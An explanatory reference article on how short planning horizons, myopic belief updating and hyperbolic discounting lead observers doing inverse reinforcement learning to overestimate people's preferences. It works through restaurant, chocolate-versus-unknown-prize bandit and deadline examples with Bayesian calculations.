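# Short planning horizons mistaken for strong preferences

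## How an observer gets from choices to preferences

People's choices are the usual evidence for what they value, but an observer can infer a preference from a choice only by assuming something about how the person plans. If the observer assumes that the person looks further ahead than she does, the inferred preferences will be wrong. Suppose a woman eats at the same restaurant every Friday and always orders the green curry. Even a year of these orders would not tell an observer why. She may like the curry better than anything else on the menu, she may expect the other dishes to be bad, or she may treat each Friday as though it were the last and so give no weight to the later dinners that finding a better dish would improve.

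Anyone who wants to act on her preferences needs to know which it is. If she has merely never looked past the coming meal, a push to try the duck might do her good; if she loves the curry, it would only annoy her. Economists, cognitive scientists and machine-learning researchers all infer preferences from choices, as Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, point out, and social networks do the same when they select which posts to show. Nor does it help simply to wait until her habits settle. *Preference Discovery*, an economic theory and experiment about tastes that people must learn through experience, concludes that preferences eventually stabilise but need not stabilise at the true ones, and that impatient people are among the less likely to learn. (In AI safety the word "myopia" also names a proposal to train AI systems to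 care only about the present step, like the "perfectly myopic agent" that Dakara and abramdemski describe on the forum LessWrong, which is a different subject.)

### What goes into a choice

Utility is a number for how much an agent values an outcome. The online textbook *Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs* (Evans, Stuhlmüller, Salvatier and colleagues, 2016–2019) gives the example of Tom, who cares only about pizza. A pizza dinner has a utility of 10 for him and steak frites a utility of 0, so he picks the Italian restaurant over the French one. Machine-learning papers often use the word "reward" instead of "utility".

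Unlike Tom, who knows what each restaurant serves, the woman with the curry doesn't know what the duck is like, so her choice also depends on her beliefs, meaning the probabilities she assigns to the different possibilities. Suppose the curry has a utility of 6 for her, and she thinks the duck is equally likely to be superb, with a utility of 10, or inedible, with a utility of 0. (These numbers and the calculations based on them are this reference's own.) The duck's expected utility, the average of its possible utilities weighted by their probabilities, is then 5, so on her last evening in town she should order the curry.

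Her Fridays form a small bandit problem, a repeated choice among options whose payoffs the chooser learns only by trying them. The name comes from slot machines, and researchers call the options "arms". *Childhood as a solution to explore–exploit tensions* gives the example of a learner facing two levers, one that she knows pays out half the time and a new one with an unknown payoff. Pulling the new lever partly to learn its payoff is exploration.

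With two Fridays left, the woman does better on average by trying the duck first. Ordering the curry both times gives her 12. If she orders the duck first, she expects 5 that evening, and a week later she can order whichever dish turned out better: the duck at 10 or the curry at 6, each with probability one half, for an average of 8. Her expected total is then 13. Knowing how good the duck is raises the expected worth of the second dinner from 6 to 8, and that gain of 2 is the value of information. In exchange, she gives up one expected point on the first evening. Each further Friday would add another 2 to the gain without increasing that loss.

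The number of Fridays she has left is the task's horizon. In the 1970s the physicist Richard Feynman turned a lunch with a friend into a mathematical problem about choosing dishes. In the version Gottlieb sets out in *Feynman's restaurant problem*, the diner orders either a new dish or the best dish so far at each meal, and has to decide how many new ones to try before settling. *Resolving Feynman's restaurant problem reveals optimal solutions and human strategies* proves that the best policy is to switch to the favourite for good once its score exceeds a threshold, which falls as the meals run out. With many nights left, it is worth holding out for something extraordinary, as Science News explains in *The math of choosing a restaurant meal*.

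A diner can follow that policy only if she counts the remaining nights. Her planning horizon, the number of steps she considers when she chooses, may be much shorter than the task's. With a planning horizon of one, she compares 6 with 5, orders the curry, and makes the same comparison the next week. *Modeling Agents* calls such a planner reward-myopic.

Impatience can also produce the same dinners. A discount factor is a number between 0 and 1 by which each further step of delay multiplies the value of a reward. At a discount factor of 0.4, next Friday's gain of 2 is worth only 0.8 to her today, less than the one point she gives up by ordering the duck, so with two Fridays left she stays with the curry. Below a discount factor of one third, she would stay with it however many Fridays remained. *Human irrationality* (2021), which examines how people's departures from rationality affect the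 inference of their rewards, models myopic behaviour by changing the discount factor. Discounting differs from a short horizon, though. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, point out that exponential discounting reduces the weight of later rewards but still looks ahead indefinitely, whereas a limited horizon cuts the look-ahead off. A large enough prize ten Fridays away would therefore change a discounter's choice, while someone who plans one Friday at a time would ignore it whatever its size.

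### Inverse planning

So far the reasoning has run forwards, from utilities and beliefs to a choice. The waiter has the choices and wants the utilities. Inverse planning, which machine-learning researchers call inverse reinforcement learning, gets them by asking which utilities would make a given model of planning produce the choices he saw. The calculation is Bayes' rule:

P(utilities | choices) ∝ P(choices | utilities, planning model) × P(utilities)

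The last factor is the prior, the waiter's opinion before he has seen her order anything. The factor before it is the likelihood, the probability that someone with those utilities, planning in the assumed way, would have chosen as she did. To get his new opinion, he multiplies the two for every candidate set of utilities and rescales the products so that they sum to one.

Some choices barely change the observer's prior. Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017), in *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, consider a person who takes a bag of four candies, one of them candy X, over a single candy of another kind. She would probably do that whatever her tastes, since four candies beat one, so the likelihood is nearly the same for every candidate utility. Giving up four other candies for X alone is improbable unless she likes X a good deal. People seem to reason this way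 without being taught. When Jern and colleagues asked participants to rank 47 such choices by how strongly each suggested a liking for one item, the rankings agreed with the model's.

The likelihood also has to leave room for mistakes, because under a model of perfect choice a single slip would have probability zero and would rule out the true utilities for good. Most of this literature uses softmax choice, in which better options are more probable but not certain:

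P(a) ∝ exp(α × EU(a))

Here EU(a) is the expected utility of action *a*, and α sets how reliably the person picks the better option. At α = 0 she chooses at random, and as α grows she gets closer to always choosing the best option. With two options, the choice probabilities depend only on the scaled gap, which is α times the difference in expected utility. She picks the better option 73 per cent of the time when the scaled gap is 1, and more than 99 per cent of the time when it is 5. *Modeling Agents* recommends the rule as simple and easy to analyse, and notes that psychologists have tested it on human choices.

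The formula does not specify how far into the future EU(a) reaches. Standard inverse reinforcement learning, as Kim and colleagues describe it, assumes that people add up reward over all future steps. A waiter who makes this assumption is an optimal-agent observer. He models the diner as planning over the whole task and treats anything else she does as random noise.

Kim and colleagues also stress that many different pairs of reward and planning process can generate the same behaviour, as the curry example shows. Suppose that ten Fridays remain and she makes no random errors. If she plans over all ten, she will never try the duck if she gives it even odds of being superb and values the curry above about 9.1, or if she values the curry at 6 but gives the duck less than about a 13 per cent chance. If she plans one Friday at a time, she will order curry all ten times even if she values it at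 only 6 and gives the duck even odds. A waiter who assumes she plans this way would see the ten curries as weak evidence of a strong preference, like the bag of four candies, because any utility above 5 would produce them. They are strong evidence of one for an optimal-agent observer who knows that she gives the duck even odds.

### Random and systematic error

An optimal-agent observer uses the softmax parameter α to allow for random mistakes, but short-sightedness produces systematic ones. As *Modeling Agents* remarks, the softmax model suits a person throwing a ball or guessing where a distant sound came from. It poorly suits the textbook's example of Fred, who predictably smokes every day even though he knows what smoking does to him and has tried several times to quit.

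The same is true of the woman. Suppose she values the curry at 6, gives the duck even odds and has ten Fridays left. If she plans over all ten and expects to choose well later, then on most evenings trying the duck now is worth 2 points more than putting it off. With α = 1 she would order the curry on such an evening only about 12 per cent of the time, and she would get through all ten Fridays without trying the duck about once in 125 million runs. More noise makes this more likely, but even at α = 0, when she is tossing a coin each week, the chance is 1 in 1,024, and no other value of α gives a higher chance. If she plans one Friday at a time, the curry beats the duck by one point every week, and noise makes ten curries in a row less likely. At α = 5 she orders the curry ten times running in more than nine runs out of ten.

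An observer who assumes she is an optimal agent therefore cannot explain ten choices of curry as noise, however much noise he allows. If he takes her beliefs as known, he can only adjust the utility of the curry, which he has to raise from 6 to above 9. Evans and colleagues warn more generally that when a systematic bias keeps someone from an option she prefers, an observer who models the bias as unstructured error may conclude that she does not prefer it. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) likewise argues that noisy rationality cannot cover all the ways people fail to act optimally, and that inferring their values accurately requires richer models of bounded rationality.

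The two kinds of error also respond differently to stakes. A softmax agent takes inefficient routes when little depends on it, but chooses better when a lot does. A short-sighted planner doesn't improve in this way when the stakes lie beyond her horizon. Noise may even help her, because if she orders carelessly she will sooner or later get the duck by accident and find out what it is like. Psychologists call this random exploration, and contrast it with directed exploration, in which people lean towards the option that would teach them more. *Temporal discounting correlates with directed exploration but not with random exploration* reports the pattern its title describes, which is roughly what one would expect if foresight and noise are separate traits.

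### Repeated choices

Softmax models usually treat each choice as an independent random draw, so they can fail to predict that someone will keep doing the same thing. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, imagine a person who can walk to work by route A, B or C. Route B is the best, but the person takes A four days in a row. If the observer holds the rewards fixed, the model still predicts B with high confidence on the fifth day, because in the model, past actions carry no information about later ones once the current situation is known. Real people are more consistent than the model predicts, because of habit, fixed biases or limited computation.

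If the observer instead revises the utilities, as inverse planning does, he learns too much from repetition rather than too little, because he counts every repeat as new evidence. Suppose the waiter is weighing a scaled utility gap of 5 in the curry's favour against a gap of 1. The probability that the woman orders the curry at one dinner is 0.993 under the larger gap and 0.731 under the smaller, a likelihood ratio of about 1.4. After ten curries, the ratio is about 21. If he began with even odds, his confidence in the larger gap rises from 58 per cent after one dinner to 96 per cent after ten. (These figures are also the reference's own arithmetic.) But the woman has not tasted the duck in that time, so her beliefs about it have not changed and she has made the same calculation each week.

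A ratio of 21 would be correct if she had made ten separate noisy decisions. Suppose instead that she chose a rule on the first Friday, with the same odds as a single softmax choice, and has followed it ever since. The other nine curries would then follow under either hypothesis, so the ratio would stay at 1.4. Laidlaw and Dragan also treat a person's choices as linked. In their model, a person picks a whole policy, a rule for what to do in each situation, and is more likely to pick a policy with a higher expected return. After four days on route A, the model predicts route A. They concede that it still assumes people are probably close to optimal, and that it may do poorly with someone whose behavior is very far from optimal.

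Even taken at face value, a ratio of 21 is evidence of a large scaled gap, but not necessarily of a strong liking. The softmax formula uses only the product of the noise parameter and the utility difference, so a scaled gap of 5 could mean that she puts the curry five points above the duck and chooses with α = 1, or that she puts it one point above and chooses with α = 5. The waiter has established only that she is consistent. A careful diner who plans one Friday at a time would be just as consistent, even if she put the curry only one point above a dish she had never tasted.

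## Chocolate or an unknown prize: the inference worked by hand

To infer how much the diner likes her curry, the waiter would have to consider different combinations of planning horizons and utilities, and see which ones fit what she ordered. *Modeling Agents* carries out this joint inference on a bandit problem small enough to solve by hand.

A player chooses repeatedly between two arms. The first always gives chocolate, which has a utility of c for her. The second gives the same prize on every trial, but she won't know what it is until she pulls that arm once. She thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that it is champagne, with a utility of 20, and otherwise it is nothing, with a utility of 0. An observer who wants to work out c knows the rest of this setup and the number of trials, and he sees her take the chocolate on the first one.

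*Modeling Agents* notes that choices among cuisines, restaurants or media channels have the same structure, since people usually know some of the options well and are unsure about the others. The textbook describes its results as trends on graphs. The numbers below are this reference's own calculations from the textbook's settings.

### When the unknown arm is worth a try

Suppose the player counts h trials, including the one she is about to play. If she tries the second arm first, there is a 30 per cent chance that she finds champagne and gains 20 − c on each of the h trials. There is a 70 per cent chance that she finds nothing, in which case she has lost one chocolate and goes back to the first arm. On average the try pays if

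0.3 × (20 − c) × h > 0.7 × c

With p for the chance of champagne and V for its utility, solving for c gives

c < pVh / (ph + 1 − p) = 6h / (0.3h + 0.7)

The right-hand side is the exploration threshold, the value of chocolate below which a player tries the unknown arm.

| Trials the player counts (h) | She tries the unknown arm if c is below |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 |
| 2 | 9.2 |
| 3 | 11.3 |
| 4 | 12.6 |
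| 6 | 14.4 |
| 9 | 15.9 |
| 10 | 16.2 |

When she counts only one trial, the threshold is the average payoff of the unknown arm, because she has no later trial in which to use what she learns. As h grows, the threshold rises towards 20 but never reaches it. Someone who likes chocolate more than champagne has no reason to try the unknown arm, however long the game lasts.

A player loses 0.3 × (20 − c) on average for each trial she puts off trying the second arm, so if she is ever going to pull it on purpose, she should do it straight away.

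### The reward-myopic player

A player may plan as if there were fewer trials than there are. *Modeling Agents* defines a reward-myopic agent as one that takes the action that would be best if the task ended C_g steps from now, where C_g is a fixed bound. The agent plans again after each step with the same bound, so the end of its plan keeps moving forward. In a task of a thousand steps, it might choose its first action by considering rewards up to step 5, its second by considering rewards up to step 6, and so on. It spreads its planning over the task and usually does much less of it than an optimal planner, which has to work out what to do in every situation that might arise before making the first move.

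In the chocolate problem, a reward-myopic player uses the same threshold, with h replaced by the smaller of C_g and the number of trials left. If c = 8 and C_g = 1, she weighs an average gain of 3.6 from trying the second arm against an average loss of 5.6, and takes the chocolate. If C_g = 2, the average gain doubles to 7.2, so she tries the second arm.

A reward-myopic agent without noise never explores when C_g = 1, because it pulls the unknown arm only if that arm's average payoff is already the higher of the two. With a longer bound it can explore, so the textbook's footnote is too strong in saying that such an agent never will. For example, a player with C_g = 2 and c = 8 explores by giving up some expected utility on the first trial for the sake of the second.

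One-step planning can also work quite well. In another of the textbook's examples, two arms pay out at random and the player is unsure how often either one pays. Over 100 trials, a one-step planner with some noise in its choices earns nearly as much on average as someone who knew the better arm from the start. If the arm it favours keeps failing to pay, the planner lowers its estimate of that arm and eventually switches to the other, even though it places no value on information. In the chocolate example, the first arm always gives chocolate, so the player's experience never gives her a reason to switch.

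### Two observers of the same choice

The optimal-agent observer assumes that the player counts every remaining trial. The joint observer considers six values of the bound C_g. In the textbook's prior, bounds of 1 and 2 have probabilities of 0.4 and 0.2, and bounds of 3, 4, 6 and 10 have 0.1 each. A player with a bound of 10 plans over the whole of any task of ten trials or fewer, so the joint observer still allows for an optimal agent in such tasks. Both observers start with the same prior on c, which gives equal probability to each whole number from 0 to 19 and to 25, with a mean of 10.2. The value 25 represents a player who would choose chocolate even over champagne.

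The textbook sets the softmax parameter α at 1,000, so players practically never choose the arm they value less. For any given c and C_g, the threshold determines what the player does, and the likelihood that she takes the chocolate is 1 or 0. Applying Bayes' rule then means removing the combinations that would have sent her to the other arm and rescaling the probabilities of the rest. The one exception in the cases below is a one-step planner with c = 6, who values the two arms equally and takes the chocolate half the time, which gives that combination a likelihood of 1/2.

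Suppose the player does the same thing whether there are nine trials or two. With nine trials, the threshold for a full planner is 15.9, which leaves the optimal-agent observer with 16, 17, 18, 19 and 25, whose mean is 19.0. With two trials, the threshold is 9.2, which leaves eleven values with a mean of 15.5.

The joint observer has to do this once for each bound:

| Planning bound (C_g) | Prior probability | Values of c that fit, out of 21 | Mean of those values | Probability after one refusal with nine trials |
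|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 14.5 | 13.6 | 54% |
| 2 | 20% | 11 | 15.5 | 20% |
| 3 | 10% | 9 | 16.6 | 8% |
| 4 | 10% | 8 | 17.1 | 7% |
| 6 | 10% | 6 | 18.3 | 6% |
| 10 | 10% | 5 | 19.0 | 5% |

The last column is the product of the second and third, rescaled. Short bounds gain probability because a short-sighted player refuses the unknown arm at more values of c. The average of the means, weighted by the final probabilities, gives 15.0 for the utility of chocolate, four points below the optimal-agent observer's figure. The joint observer still thinks she may well love chocolate, and gives a 46 per cent probability to a c of 16 or more, which the optimal-agent observer regards as certain.

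Repeating the calculation for other task lengths gives the following means.

| Number of trials | c, optimal-agent observer | c, joint observer | C_g, joint observer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any choice | 10.2 | 10.2 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 15.5 | 14.6 | 2.9 |
| 3 | 16.6 | 14.9 | 2.7 |
| 5 | 17.7 | 15.0 | 2.5 |
| 9 | 19.0 | 15.0 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 19.8 | 15.0 | 2.2 |

This agrees with what *Modeling Agents* reports from its own program for tasks of two to nine trials. The two observers' estimates diverge as the task gets longer. The optimal-agent observer keeps raising his estimate of c, because a full planner gives up more by refusing when the task is longer, so he needs to assume a stronger liking to explain the refusal. The joint observer has another explanation, and he lowers his estimate of C_g slightly.

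An observer who assumed that everyone plans one step ahead would make the opposite mistake. Suppose a player with c = 12 plans over all ten trials and therefore tries the unknown arm. The one-step observer concludes that chocolate is worth at most 6 to her, with a mean estimate of 2.8. The optimal-agent observer, who is right about her planning this time, concludes only that c is at most 16, with a mean estimate of 8.0.

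Researchers now fit planning and preferences together in richer settings. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, studied language models playing three games in which private and common interests conflict. They estimated how much weight each model gave to its own payoff, other players' payoffs, inequality and the environment. They also estimated a discount factor and the probability that any given decision came from one-step planning, whereas a player in the textbook's problem keeps the same bound on every trial. Their joint estimates predicted unseen choices better than a benchmark that assumed optimal planning.

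### How large the mistake can get

With the textbook's numbers, a one-step planner refuses whenever c is above 6. However long the task, her refusal alone never forces the optimal-agent observer to conclude that c is above 20. His lower limit on c can therefore exceed the true value by at most 14.

The size of the gap depends on the prize, though. If the chance of champagne falls to 1 per cent and its utility rises to 600, the average payoff of the unknown arm is still 6, so a one-step planner with c = 8 still takes chocolate. A full planner with 100 trials ahead of her would refuse the unknown arm only if chocolate were worth more than about 300. The optimal-agent observer therefore concludes that chocolate is worth more than about 300 to someone for whom it is worth 8. An even rarer and larger prize would increase the error further.

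The textbook grew out of earlier research papers, including *Learning the Preferences of Bounded Agents*, a 2015 workshop paper that made this point in general terms. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Owain Evans*, reports that the paper added "greedy" and "myopic" planners to a model of preference inference. It used everyday scenarios to show that algorithms that assume an optimal agent draw mistaken conclusions about such planners, and that the mistakes "can get arbitrarily bad".

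### Three players who never try the second arm

Return to the original prizes and suppose that there are ten trials. The chocolate lover has a c of 17 and plans over all ten. Her threshold is 16.2, so she is right, by her own lights, to leave the unknown arm alone. The short-sighted player has a c of only 8 and a C_g of 1. The pessimist also has a c of 8 and plans over all ten trials, but she thinks there is only a 5 per cent chance of champagne. For a full planner with a c of 8, any chance below 6.25 per cent is too small to justify the try:

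p < c / (10V − 9c) = 8 / (200 − 72) = 0.0625

All three take chocolate ten times. The threshold for the two full planners falls as the trials run out, which gives them no reason to switch, and the short-sighted player compares 8 with 6 every time.

Only the short-sighted player is making a mistake given what she believes. Ten chocolates are worth 80 to her. If she tried the other arm first, she would have a 30 per cent chance of ten champagnes, worth 200, and a 70 per cent chance of nine chocolates, worth 72. Under her own beliefs, her expected total would be 110.4, so she loses an expected 30.4 by not looking further ahead. In the textbook's program the second arm is empty, so a player who tried it would end up with one chocolate fewer.

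Both of the textbook's observers know that the player gives champagne a 30 per cent chance, so neither would consider the pessimist. Outside a textbook, an observer seldom knows what chance a person gives each prize. Evans notes in *Bayesian computational models for inferring preferences* that preferences are harder to infer when a person may have inaccurate beliefs or make inefficient plans. In this example, either one alone is enough to make a mild liking for chocolate look like a strong one.

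### Why more of the same choices do not help

After a player first chooses chocolate, neither observer can rule out any more combinations of c and C_g by watching her for longer. A player who refuses the unknown arm with ten trials left will also refuse it with nine left, because her threshold is no higher and she has learned nothing in between. Every later chocolate therefore has a likelihood of 1 under each combination that survived the first.

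The one exception is the one-step planner with c = 6, who values the two arms equally and would choose chocolate ten times in a row only by chance. The joint observer therefore gives that combination almost no weight, and his mean for c rises from 15.0 to 15.2. With noisier players, a long run of chocolates would also rule out some combinations in which the arms are nearly equal. It would still not rule out the chocolate lover, the short-sighted player or the pessimist, provided that each chooses reliably.

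Another ten-trial game with a new unknown arm wouldn't help either, if the odds and prizes were the same. Statisticians and economists say that data identify a quantity if an unlimited amount of data of that kind would leave only one possible value for it. Ten-trial games in which the player always takes chocolate do not identify c.

The remaining trials don't reveal the optimal-agent observer's error either, because he expects chocolate on every one and sees it chosen each time. Good predictions within one unchanging task are therefore weak evidence that an observer has inferred the utilities correctly. Abels and colleagues ran a harder test and found that a model fitted to choices in one game kept some predictive value in the other two.

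### Showing the player what she is missing

Suppose instead that someone shows the player what is in the second arm without using up a trial. She now chooses between two prizes she knows, so neither her look-ahead nor her earlier beliefs matter. If the arm is empty, which on the odds given happens in 70 per cent of cases, all three players carry on with chocolate and the observer learns nothing from their choices.

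If the arm holds champagne, the observer learns whether c is above or below 20. A player with a c of 25 stays with chocolate, which proves that she prefers it to champagne. The three players above all switch, including the chocolate lover, who likes champagne even more. After a switch, the optimal-agent observer rules out a c of 25 and lowers his mean from 19.8 to 18.0. The joint observer lowers his from 15.0 to 13.9, so the two means are still about four points apart.

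A prize of middling value works better. Suppose the observer offers the player a visible prize that he knows is worth 12 to her, in place of a chocolate. The chocolate lover turns it down, and the other two accept. With a series of such offers, he could measure c as precisely as he liked without assuming anything about planning. But he still would not know why a player with a c of 8 had not tried the unknown arm.

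He could learn something about that by charging for the look inside. For each trial that she counts, a player who would otherwise stick to chocolate gains p × (20 − c) on average from knowing what the arm holds, and the total is the most she should pay. The short-sighted player would pay up to 3.6, whether five trials remain or ten. The pessimist would pay 3 with five trials left and 6 with ten, and the chocolate lover 4.5 and 9. A price that doubles when the number of trials doubles is the mark of someone who is counting them all. (The comparison supposes that she pays at once, in something whose utility the observer knows.)

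### Changing the number of trials

Changing the number of trials is a simpler way to find out whether a player takes that number into account. Shortening the task does nothing here, since a player who refuses with ten trials left would also refuse with fewer. Lengthening it raises the threshold only for full planners. The chocolate lover starts trying the unknown arm when there are at least 14 trials, and the pessimist when there are at least 13. The short-sighted player never tries it, however many trials there are.

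| Player | Ten trials | Twenty trials | Offered a known prize worth 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chocolate lover (c = 17, plans fully) | Chocolate | Tries the unknown arm | Keeps chocolate |
| Short-sighted player (c = 8, C_g = 1) | Chocolate | Chocolate | Takes the prize |
| Pessimist (c = 8, plans fully, 5% chance) | Chocolate | Tries the unknown arm | Takes the prize |

The observer can tell all three players apart only by using both tests. A player with a c of 25 won't respond to a longer task, and neither will the short-sighted player, so the observer also needs to put the champagne in plain view to distinguish them. An extreme pessimist won't respond to a longer task either. With 100 trials and a c of 8, she still has no reason to try the arm if she puts the chance of champagne below about 0.7 per cent. The observer could tell her the true odds. If she believes him and starts exploring,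 her beliefs were what had stopped her.

A player whose choice changes with the number of trials gives the observer far more information than one whose choice stays the same. Suppose a player takes chocolate when there are two trials, then immediately tries a fresh unknown arm when there are ten. A bound of 2 is now impossible, because a player with that bound would have treated the two tasks alike. A bound of 1 is possible only in the tied case, c = 6, where two coin tosses could have produced the two choices. The joint observer's mean for C_g rises to 6.6. His mean for c is 11.7, and the optimal-agent observer's is 13.0. Their estimates of c now differ by 1.3 points, compared with nearly five after a refusal with ten trials. Psychologists have used such changes in the number of trials in laboratory bandit tasks.

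The test assumes that the player's planning bound stays the same when the task changes. Kim and colleagues let the depth of planning vary with the situation, and cite evidence that people adjust it to the demands of the task. Someone who thinks two steps ahead in a short game might think six ahead in a long one, if the length prompts her to take more care. Her change of behaviour would then show that she looked far enough ahead in the long game, but not how she reached her decision in the short one.

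### How much depends on the prior

The joint observer's estimate of 15.0 rests on a prior that gave one-step planning a 40 per cent chance before the player had done anything. A sceptic could say that he found short-sightedness because he had put it there. The way to check is to change the prior on C_g and run the calculation again:

| Prior on planning | Mean of c, two trials | Mean of c, nine trials |
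|---|---|---|
| Full planning for certain | 15.5 | 19.0 |
| 99% full planning, 1% one-step | 15.4 | 18.8 |
| 90% full planning, 10% one-step | 15.2 | 17.7 |
| Equal weight on the six bounds | 15.1 | 16.0 |
| The textbook's prior | 14.6 | 15.0 |
| 50% full planning, 50% one-step | 14.4 | 15.0 |
| One-step planning for certain | 13.6 | 13.6 |

The sceptic is right about the size of the correction. With nine trials, the estimate can range from 13.6 to 19.0, depending on how common the observer thinks short-sightedness is. He cannot settle this from the refusal alone, because it multiplies the odds of one-step planning against full planning by only 2.9. An observer who initially gave one-step planning a probability of 10 per cent would raise it to 24 per cent.

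The direction of the correction, however, does not depend on the prior. The joint observer's mean is a weighted average of the means for the separate bounds, and with nine trials the mean for full planning is the highest of them, so any weight on shorter bounds lowers the estimate. The optimal-agent observer also has a prior on C_g, the most extreme one in the table. With two trials this prior makes little difference, because a full planner looks barely further ahead than a one-step planner, but it affects his conclusion more as the task gets longer.

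Both observers' estimates also depend on the prior for c. For a given bound, a refusal sets only a lower limit on the utility of chocolate, so the mean depends on how likely the observer considers each value above that limit. If c could be any whole number from 0 to 40 with equal probability, the mean after a refusal with nine trials would be 28.0 for the optimal-agent observer and 24.9 for the joint observer. Both means are much higher than before and slightly closer together because more of the possible values now lie above every threshold.

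The prior on C_g matters much less after a player changes behaviour. For the player who refused with two trials and explored with ten, the mean for c is between 11.7 and 13.0 under every prior in the table except certainty of one-step planning. An observer with that prior would have to conclude that c = 6 and that the player made both choices by coin toss, which has a probability of only about 1 in 84 under his model.

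## Restaurant searches, doughnuts and deadlines: other forms of short-sightedness

The short-sighted player takes chocolate because she ignores what she could earn on later trials. Other planners count every future reward but still pass over the better option, either because they do not expect to learn anything useful along the way or because they give too little weight to rewards a few steps away. An observer who assumes full planning misjudges their preferences too.

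### A visitor who does not expect to learn

In a problem called Restaurant Search, from *Modeling Agents*, a visitor to a foreign city looks for dinner without a smartphone. She can judge an unfamiliar restaurant only by walking up to it and seeing how busy it is. She already knows restaurant A, which is worth 3 to her. D and E are farther away. One is worth 5 and the other 0, but she doesn't know which. B and C are closer than D and E, and each could be worth any whole number from 0 to 5. Every step she walks subtracts 0.01 from her total.

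If she plans fully, she walks to D and looks through the window. She learns about both D and E from what she sees, so she can count on a dinner worth 5, minus a few hundredths for the walk.

An update-myopic agent counts all future rewards but plans as if it would stop learning after C_m steps. If D and E are farther away than that, the visitor expects that she still won't be able to tell them apart when she arrives. Picking one blindly would give her 2.5 on average, so she prefers A. She might check B first if she can reach it within C_m steps. If she falls back on A whenever B turns out to be worse, she can expect 3.5 on average, before subtracting the penalty for walking.

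The textbook builds this limit into the way the agent imagines its future beliefs. Let b be the agent's current belief, a probability for each possible state of the world, and let d be the number of steps ahead that an imagined action lies. After imagining action *a* and observation *o*, the agent expects to hold the belief

b′(s′) ∝ I(s′, a, o, d) × Σ T(s, a, s′) b(s)

The sum runs over the states *s* the visitor might be in now, and T is the probability that action *a* leads from *s* to *s′*. For an ordinary Bayesian planner, I is always the probability of observing *o* in state *s′*. For an update-myopic agent, I is that probability only while d is less than C_m. Once d reaches C_m, I equals 1, so the observation has no effect on the imagined belief. The visitor still predicts where she will be standing, because that follows from her own steps, but not what she will see there.

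In reality she keeps learning. If she passed D on the way to somewhere else, she would see the crowd inside and change her plans. Evans and colleagues called the same limit "bounded value of information" in slides on their preference-inference work.

Suppose that D and E are ten steps farther away than A, and that an observer who assumes the visitor is an optimal agent watches her walk straight to A. He knows what she believes about the restaurants and how much she dislikes walking, so he concludes that A is worth at least about 4.9 to her, when its true value is 3. An observer who knew that she was update-myopic would conclude only that A is worth more than about 2.4.

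If the optimal-agent observer knew the value of A but not how much utility she loses by walking, he would instead overestimate that loss. To explain why she gave up a dinner worth 5 for one worth 3, he would have to suppose that she loses at least 0.2 with each step, twenty times the true figure. He would think her lazy and might recommend restaurants close to her hotel.

### Why the same agent explores in bandit problems

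With C_m = 1, an update-myopic agent expects to learn only from its next action. This is enough to make it explore in many bandit problems, because it can learn about any arm by pulling it. But in Restaurant Search, the visitor has to walk several steps before she can learn anything about D.

Operations researchers call the C_m = 1 rule the knowledge gradient policy. With h trials left, it gives each arm the score

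expected payoff now + (h − 1) × expected rise in the best arm's average

and pulls the arm with the highest score. In the chocolate problem with c = 8 and ten trials, the best average is currently 8. A look at the unknown arm would raise it to 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 8 = 11.6 in expectation. The unknown arm therefore scores 6 + 9 × 3.6 = 38.4, and chocolate, which has nothing left to teach, scores 8. The player tries the unknown arm. Because one pull reveals everything about it, her threshold is the same as a full planner's, and an optimal-agent observer would read her choices correctly.

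*Modeling Agents* reports that the update-myopic rule is optimal in certain special bandit problems, performs well in bandits generally and fits human choices. In the textbook's small simulation of five-trial games, an update-myopic agent scores about as well as an optimal planner. Its computing time also grows more slowly than the planner's as games get longer.

Planning around the result of a single pull can still fail when that pull reveals too little. Suppose a familiar arm always pays 0.53, and an unfamiliar one pays 1 with a probability that is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.6. A win would raise the player's estimate of the unfamiliar arm only from 0.50 to 0.52. Since no single result could change her choice, she sees no value in trying it and stays with the familiar arm. A full planner with 100 trials would try the unfamiliar arm, because two wins in a row would raise the estimate to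 0.54 and leave plenty of trials to benefit from it. The optimal-agent observer would then overestimate the familiar arm, much as he does with chocolate.

People also seem to plan each search for information as if it were their last. Gabaix, Laibson and colleagues call this rule directed cognition and tested it in *Costly Information Acquisition*. In one of their games, a student could take a sure $1 or pay $1 at a time to inspect two risky projects. One had a 9 per cent chance of paying $21 and the other a 76 per cent chance of paying $10. Directed cognition picks the $10 project first, which would be the right choice if she could make only one inspection. Someone who plans the whole search inspects the $21 project first, because she can still turn to the $10 project if it fails. In five games of this kind, 63 per cent of the first moves by 129 students followed directed cognition and 34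 per cent followed the optimal order.

The students had little reason to do better, though, because the optimal order in this game earns $7.11 on average and the short-sighted order earns $7.03. An observer who assumed that students planned optimally would also make only a small error. If a student started with the $10 project, he would infer that she valued the $21 prize at less than $19.80.

### Leaving the work until the last day

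*Modeling Agents* also has a deadline problem, in which there is nothing to learn. A person has ten days to finish a task. The work has a utility of −1 and brings a reward R a day later, and the reward shrinks by 0.1 for each day she waits. She does the work on the last possible day. A full planner would never delay like this, because a task worth doing is worth most on the first day.

Hyperbolic discounting can explain the delay. A hyperbolic discounter multiplies a reward or cost that is d steps away by 1/(1 + kd), where k sets how strongly she discounts. Suppose k = 2 and R = 4. On the first day, starting at once is worth −1 + 4/3 = 0.33 to her, while starting tomorrow is worth −1/3 + 3.9/5 = 0.45. She decides to start tomorrow, but the next day she makes the same comparison and puts it off again. On the last possible day, the work is worth −1 + 3.2/3 = 0.07, so she does it. The delay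 has cut her undiscounted net gain from 3 to 2.2.

The textbook compares two observers who see her choices day by day. Neither knows how large the reward is or how noisy her choices are. The first assumes that she does not discount, while the second also considers four positive values of the discount rate k, up to 4. With two days left and the work still undone, the first observer is almost sure that the reward isn't worth the work, and gives a probability of 0.005 that she will do it at the last minute. The second gives about 0.2.

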